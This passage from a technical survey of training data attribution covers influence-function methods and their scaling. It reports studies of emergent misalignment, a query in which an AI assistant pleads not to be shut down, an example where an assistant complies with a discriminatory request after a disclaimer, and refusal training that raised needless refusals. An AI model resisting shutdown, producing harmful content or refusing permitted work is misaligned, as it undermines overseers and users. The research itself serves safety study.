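(1 − α)² · c/(c − 1) for the same class, and −(1 − α)² · c/(c − 1)² for different classes

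With c classes, the same-class term is c − 1 times as large as the different-class term. That makes it nine times as large with ten classes, but the two terms are equal in size with two classes, so on two-class tasks the noise must come from the features.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the method by randomly changing labels in four datasets, including movie reviews and sentence pairs, and checking how many of the examples ranked most harmful were mislabelled. The class-based scores were more accurate and less variable for three of the four influence measures. The exception was cosine similarity between gradients, which ignores the gradients' size, even though size helps identify wrong labels. Random label changes are probably easier to detect than real annotation mistakes, which tend to occur on ambiguous examples.

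The search has to cover the whole training set, but only once. The gradients of the reference examples can be averaged first, so one pass over MultiNLI would take about as long as a full search for a single test example, however many reference examples there are.

### Tracing unwanted behaviour in language models

A large language model's fault is often a general tendency that no single wrong answer represents well. In emergent misalignment, for example, fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as bad medical advice, makes it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) argues that influence functions suit this problem poorly, because scores based on one response tend to favour training examples with similar wording.

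Their method replaces the test loss with the strength of a concept inside the model. Researchers can often find a direction v in a layer's activations that corresponds to a trait such as "evil" or flattery. The strength of the trait for input x is f_v(x) = v · a(x), where a(x) is the layer's activation vector. In the sign convention used above, the influence on the concept is

I_v(z) = −∇f_v(x_test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

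A positive score means that extra weight on z would strengthen the trait.

Kowal and colleagues also derived two faster scores by dropping H⁻¹ and most of the gradient computation. Projection Difference measures how much further the training response lies along v than the model's own response to the same prompt. Vector Filter uses only the training response, v · a(z). It is a similarity search much like FastIF's preselection, with a concept in place of the test example. For 1,000 training examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, about the same as ordinary influence functions, while Projection Difference took 142 seconds and Vector Filter took 57. The times for Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions exclude preparing the Hessian approximation.

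They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on four datasets covering biased opinions, insecure code, bad medical advice and mathematical mistakes. Half of each dataset was benign and half was harmful. They then removed the examples with the highest or lowest scores, retrained, and had another language model rate the retrained models' traits. Concept Influence separated the data better than ordinary influence functions throughout, but Projection Difference reduced flattery more in Qwen on the opinion and medical data. Vector Filter did well where the training data resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed completely to find the mathematical mistakes that made the model "evil".

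On OASST1, a real collection of assistant conversations, fine-tuning Qwen2-7B on all the data raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score, with an "evil" score of 0.8. Vector Filter needs the least compute of the methods and did best here, but the safety gain is small in absolute terms because all the "evil" scores were low.

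In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) used training sets in which every example was harmful. After training on bad career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the data barely changed this rate. Removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%. Using a classifier's harmfulness ratings to choose which examples to remove had a smaller effect.

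These results are averages over 12 training runs, which makes them more reliable than most retraining results. Scores from different runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, far above the near-zero correlations Karthikeyan and Søgaard found for small image classifiers. Scores from other models worked less well for choosing which data to remove. Filtering fell far short of removing the model's misalignment, and training on a random 5% of the data produced about as much misalignment as training on the full set.

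Broader behaviours have proved harder to remove. In *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to filter out the data behind habits such as bold formatting and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of the behaviours they tested in OLMo models, filtering often had very little effect. Such habits may be spread over so many training examples that the ones left after filtering are enough to teach them.

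Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested the assumption behind FastIF's correction method more directly. They selected 2.5% of the fine-tuning data for its influence on whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions. In four language models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. This counts against the idea that FastIF's few extra steps after training stand in for retraining with more weight on the same examples, though it does not contradict the gains from those steps.

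Rewriting the responses in the selected examples worked much better, and it also worked better than rewriting responses in random examples. Influence scores were therefore useful for choosing which examples to rewrite, even though the original responses had little measurable effect. When Luo and colleagues used the same approach to make OLMo2-7B refuse harmful requests, its score on one set of harmful prompts rose from 0.79 to 0.88, but its score on XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, fell from 0.52 to 0.25.

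## How is attribution scaled today, and does preselection hold up?

FastIF saves time by scoring fewer training examples. Most later methods instead reuse computation so they can score a whole training set or a large sample of it. The first step was to reuse the Hessian for every test example, and the next was to reuse the training gradients.

### One Hessian for every test example

LiSSA estimates s_test directly, so it has to start again for each new test example. Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Up Influence Functions*, replaced it with Arnoldi iteration, an older algorithm for finding a matrix's largest eigenvalues:

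1. Start from a random vector v and multiply by H again and again, which gives v, Hv, H²v and so on. At each step, subtract any overlap with the earlier vectors, so that the results form a set of perpendicular axes.
2. Write H in terms of these axes. After 200 steps this gives a matrix of about 200 × 200, and its largest eigenvalues approximate those of H.
3. Keep the largest eigenvalues λ_i and their directions e_i.

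A developer does this once per model. The influence of any training example on any test example is then

I(z, z_test) ≈ −Σ (e_i · ∇L(z_test)) (e_i · ∇L(z)) / λ_i

Inverting the Hessian now only requires dividing by a few numbers. Schioppa and colleagues reported speed-ups of three to four orders of magnitude over LiSSA. They ran the method on transformers with up to 300 million parameters and datasets of up to 100 million examples.

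The approximation keeps the directions in which the loss curves most steeply, although H⁻¹ gives the most weight to the flattest ones. Schioppa and colleagues defended this choice partly by arguing that estimates in the flat directions are noisier. If the estimate of H contains random error, the variance of the result in direction e_i grows as 1/λ_i², so a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 has about a hundred times the variance of one with eigenvalue 1. Dropping the flat directions removes the least reliable part of the estimate, but it also removes any real influence in those directions.

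Schioppa and colleagues also argued that scoring only a subset of the training data, as FastIF does, may bias the results and attribute a failure to the wrong examples, and that it cannot find mislabelled examples across a dataset. But they accepted that FastIF is compatible with their own approach and that the two should give a larger speed-up together. If a reusable Hessian made the time for s_test negligible, FastIF would need about 25 seconds for 1,000 candidates without parallel processing, nearly 290 times faster than the original two hours.

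### Reaching 52 billion parameters

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* extended the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. It used a different reusable Hessian, EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately. A layer's gradient on one token is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal coming back from its output. EK-FAC assumes that the two are statistically independent, so it can store one matrix for the inputs and another for the error signals instead of the layer's full Hessian. For a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, the full Hessian would have 5.6 trillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 10 million in total. A further pass over the data corrects the eigenvalues. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and orders of magnitude faster.

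That still left a gradient to compute for every training sequence. The researchers tried two ways to reduce this work. One was to use TF-IDF, a measure of word overlap that gives rare words more weight, to preselect which sequences to score. The other was query batching, which computes each training gradient once and uses it for dozens of queries.

The study's results show why a word-overlap filter can bias the search. One query was a dialogue in which an AI assistant asks not to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential sequences all shared short runs of words with the query but had little to do with its meaning. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top sequences shared few words with the query but had a similar theme. The first was a scene in which a computer called Hal pleads with its crew to stay. A filter based on shared words is likely to discard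 such sequences, which matters more for larger models. The filter also ignores word order, whereas influence fell to nearly zero when the order of key phrases was reversed. Even so, the filtered search found one thematically related text, about living with chronic illness. FastIF compares the model's features, so it depends less on exact wording.

Query batching avoids this bias but needs a lot of memory, because each query's s_test is as large as the part of the model under study. The solution was to compress each layer's share to a rank-32 matrix, which reduces 2.4 million numbers to about 123,000 for the layer described above. The compression may affect the rankings. When Sindlinger and colleagues compared batched scores with two other ways of applying the same kind of Hessian, the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75. However, they used just 16 query pairs per query type, and batching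 found at most six percentage points fewer relevant examples than the best alternative.

Even with batching, the study could search only a fraction of the pre-training data.

### Storing compressed gradients

Query batching recomputes the training gradients for every new batch. The current alternative is to compute them once and store them in compressed form. LoGRA (2024) shrinks each layer's gradient matrix by multiplying it on each side by a random matrix. Shrinking it further saves space but reduces accuracy.

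*LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) shrinks the matrix less and then stores it as the product of two thin matrices, usually a single column and a single row. For the 3,072 × 768 layer, dividing both dimensions by four leaves 147,456 numbers per training example, and storing only a column and a row reduces that to 960.

LoRIF also simplifies the Hessian, which it approximates from the training gradients. It finds the main directions in which these gradients vary and divides a gradient's component in each direction by σ_i² + λ, where σ_i is the strength of the variation in that direction and λ is the damping term. It divides the rest of the gradient by λ. Unlike the Arnoldi method, LoRIF keeps the flat directions, but it treats them all alike.

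Li and colleagues tested LoRIF on models as large as Apertus-70B, which has 70 billion parameters and had 3.8 million fine-tuning examples. The table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B, with 2.2 million fine-tuning examples and 1,000 queries. RepSim ranks training examples by how similar their final-layer features are to the query's, much as FastIF's preselection does. To measure the effect of a training step, Li and colleagues trained the model for one step on the eight top-ranked examples and recorded how much more probable the queried response became. For relevance, another language model rated how closely the top example matched the query, from 1 to 5.

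| Method | Storage (GiB) | Seconds for 1,000 queries | Effect of one training step (%) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepSim | 17 | 7 | 0.14 | 2.83 |
| LoGRA | 1,639 | 782 | 0.55 | 2.49 |
| LoRIF, smaller index | 81 | 36 | 0.50 | not rated |
| LoRIF, larger index | 647 | 470 | 0.99 | 3.04 |

With the larger index, a query takes less than half a second, but building the index took 72 hours on one GPU. That adds more than four minutes per query if the index is used for 1,000 queries, and less than three seconds if it is used for 100,000. The index for Apertus-70B took 200 hours on two GPUs.

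RepSim found examples that looked more relevant than LoGRA's, but training on them had only about a quarter of the effect of training on LoGRA's. This comparison somewhat favours gradient-based methods, because the effect of a small training step depends directly on how well the gradients line up. But RepSim also did badly when Li and colleagues trained GPT2-small, a much smaller model, on random halves of its training data and checked how well each method predicted the resulting losses. The average rank correlation was 0.01 for RepSim, 0.34 for the best version of LoRIF and 0.39 for EK-FAC. EK-FAC took 20 hours to process 487 queries, while LoRIF took under five minutes.

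Li and colleagues also tested removing single examples. They trained GPT2-small on 1,024 sequences, removed 50 of them one at a time, and repeated everything with 50 random seeds. Averaging over the seeds removed much of the random variation between runs. LoRIF's scores had an average rank correlation of 0.40 with the measured effects.

These results concern RepSim as a final ranking. FastIF uses similarity only to make a shortlist, which the influence scores can reorder, but they cannot recover an example that the shortlist left out. In OLMo's training data, LoRIF and LoGRA both ranked the same example first for many sensitive queries, on subjects such as verbal abuse and legal negligence. In that example, the assistant notes its safety concerns, adds a disclaimer and then writes the discriminatory monologue that the user asked for. RepSim retrieved texts on similar topics for those queries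 but not this example, so a similarity shortlist might miss it too. The model may have learned a general habit of adding a disclaimer and then complying, but Li and colleagues did not remove the example and retrain to check.

Li and colleagues released their code, and the open-source library Bergson includes several ways of approximating the Hessian.

### Do similarity and influence produce the same rankings?

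In *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared 12 methods. Four used gradients, including one with an approximate Hessian. Three used the model's internal states, two used separate text-embedding models, and three used word overlap. They fine-tuned seven language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on each of five tasks: general instructions, mathematics, code, reading comprehension and a benchmark for tracing facts. For each of the 35 resulting models, they scored 1,000 random training documents.

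They measured agreement in three ways:

- **Representations.** Do the two methods treat the same documents as similar to each other?
- **Rankings.** How well do the two methods' scores correlate across all 1,000 documents?
- **Pairs.** Given one method's scores for two documents, how accurately can a simple model predict which of them the other method ranks higher? Guessing would be right half the time.

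The correlation between gradient-based and embedding-based rankings was negligible. Accuracy on pairs was consistently above 75% only between methods of the same kind. Between methods of different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. The pattern was stable across models. Schoenegger and Roth therefore advise filtering examples with a method of the same kind as the more compute-intensive one that follows. FastIF instead filters by internal features and then scores with gradients.

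An earlier study on BERT, *An Empirical Comparison of Instance Attribution Methods for NLP* (Pezeshkpour et al., 2021), had somewhat more favourable results for similarity. It compared embedding similarity with four gradient-based methods. According to Schoenegger and Roth, similarity correlated modestly with the gradient-based methods, while some gradient methods that need little compute correlated highly with more compute-intensive ones that use the Hessian.

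FastIF used BERT, and the difference between tasks may matter as much as the difference between models. Schoenegger and Roth studied text generation and note that simpler classification tasks could give different results. One plausible reason is that a single feature vector captures much less of a generated text's gradient, which sums over the predictions at every token, than of a classifier's last-layer gradient.

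A shortlist chosen by similarity can keep many of the most influential examples even if similarity and influence hardly correlate overall, so a low correlation over 1,000 random documents also does not show how many it would keep. FastIF's shortlists kept far more of these examples than chance would.

The advice to filter with the same kind of method has a weakness too. Plain gradient similarity predicted the order of pairs well for the Hessian-based method, but the correlation between their rankings was negligible. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on pairs without agreeing on the full ranking. But one of their measures, Kendall's rank correlation τ, also counts pairs, because two methods put (1 + τ)/2 of all pairs in the same order. Their pair test fits a new model for each test example, and that model can learn to reverse the order. The most likely explanation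 is that the two rankings agree for some test examples and are reversed for others. If so, a shortlist from the top of one ranking would sometimes come from the bottom of the other.

LoRIF's experiments also suggest that leaving out the Hessian makes attribution much less accurate. On GPT2-small, with gradients compressed to the same size, plain dot products had a correlation of 0.06 with the retraining results, compared with 0.31 for LoGRA.

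### Where a shortlist still makes sense

Preselection is still attractive when there are few queries. FastIF's search needs only one forward pass per training example, while an index like LoRIF's needs a gradient for every training example before the first query can be run.

For larger numbers of queries, a developer can keep the fast search and change what it compares. If H is positive definite, the influence formula can be rewritten as

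I(z, z_test) = −(H^(−1/2) ∇L(z_test)) · (H^(−1/2) ∇L(z))

Each example now has a single vector that already includes the effect of the Hessian. Sindlinger and colleagues used compressed vectors of this type, scaled to unit length. The training examples whose vectors are nearest to a test example's are also the ones scored as most helpful to it, so selecting by similarity no longer conflicts with selecting by influence. One could also train an encoder to reproduce influence rankings, which would avoid computing a gradient for each new query, but its shortlists would be no more accurate than the scores it learned from.

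Researchers also commonly use random candidate sets. Sindlinger and colleagues scored 5 million of the 146 million sentences in their main training set. Random sampling does not favour similar wording, but a sample of this size misses about 97% of the most influential sentences.

### Do high-scoring examples have the relevant property?

Most of these tests compare one set of scores with another, or with changes in loss. Sindlinger and colleagues asked whether the top-ranked examples contain what the model needed to learn. They trained small GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens and proceeded as follows:

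1. Choose a property, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and find the training sentences that contain it.
2. Train one model on all the data and another without those sentences.
3. Keep the test items that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
4. Rank the training sentences by their influence on those items, and count how many of the top ten contain the property.

Each test item pairs a correct sentence with an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Each method ranks training sentences by the difference between their influence on the two. The table shows the average share of the ten top-ranked sentences that contained the property, for the model trained on 5.6 billion tokens. Gradient similarity uses no Hessian, TrackStar estimates one from compressed gradients, and K-FAC is EK-FAC without the eigenvalue correction.

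| Construction | Test items | Gradient similarity | TrackStar | K-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 69 | 77% | 78% | 86% |
| "I'm not playing anymore" | 33 | 35% | 45% | 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 191 | 37% | 15% | 50% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 354 | 12% | 20% | 30% |

K-FAC did best on all four constructions. For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, TrackStar did best, but no method exceeded 35%. The factual test is also weaker, because removing the supporting sentences lowered accuracy by less than four percentage points.

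Many of the other top-ranked sentences were indirectly relevant. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts in the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names involved, and 19% mentioned both. A model may learn from such partial evidence, so a low share in this test does not prove that the scores are wrong.

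Sindlinger and colleagues also ran BM25, a standard keyword search, on the same items. It scored 100% on reflexive pronouns such as "himself", because the two test sentences differ only in the pronoun and the researchers had identified the relevant training sentences by searching for those same words. It matched K-FAC on questions like "Which girls ran?" and did worse than the best influence method on everything else.

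Keyword search did poorly on facts partly because it matched only the word that differed between the two sentences, such as "France" or "Germany". Its results improved substantially when it used the whole correct statement instead. When influence scores were also computed from the correct statement alone, they changed little for facts and for two of the constructions, but became much less accurate for "anymore" and "himself". A developer who has a model's output but no matching incorrect version would probably get weaker results on cases like these.
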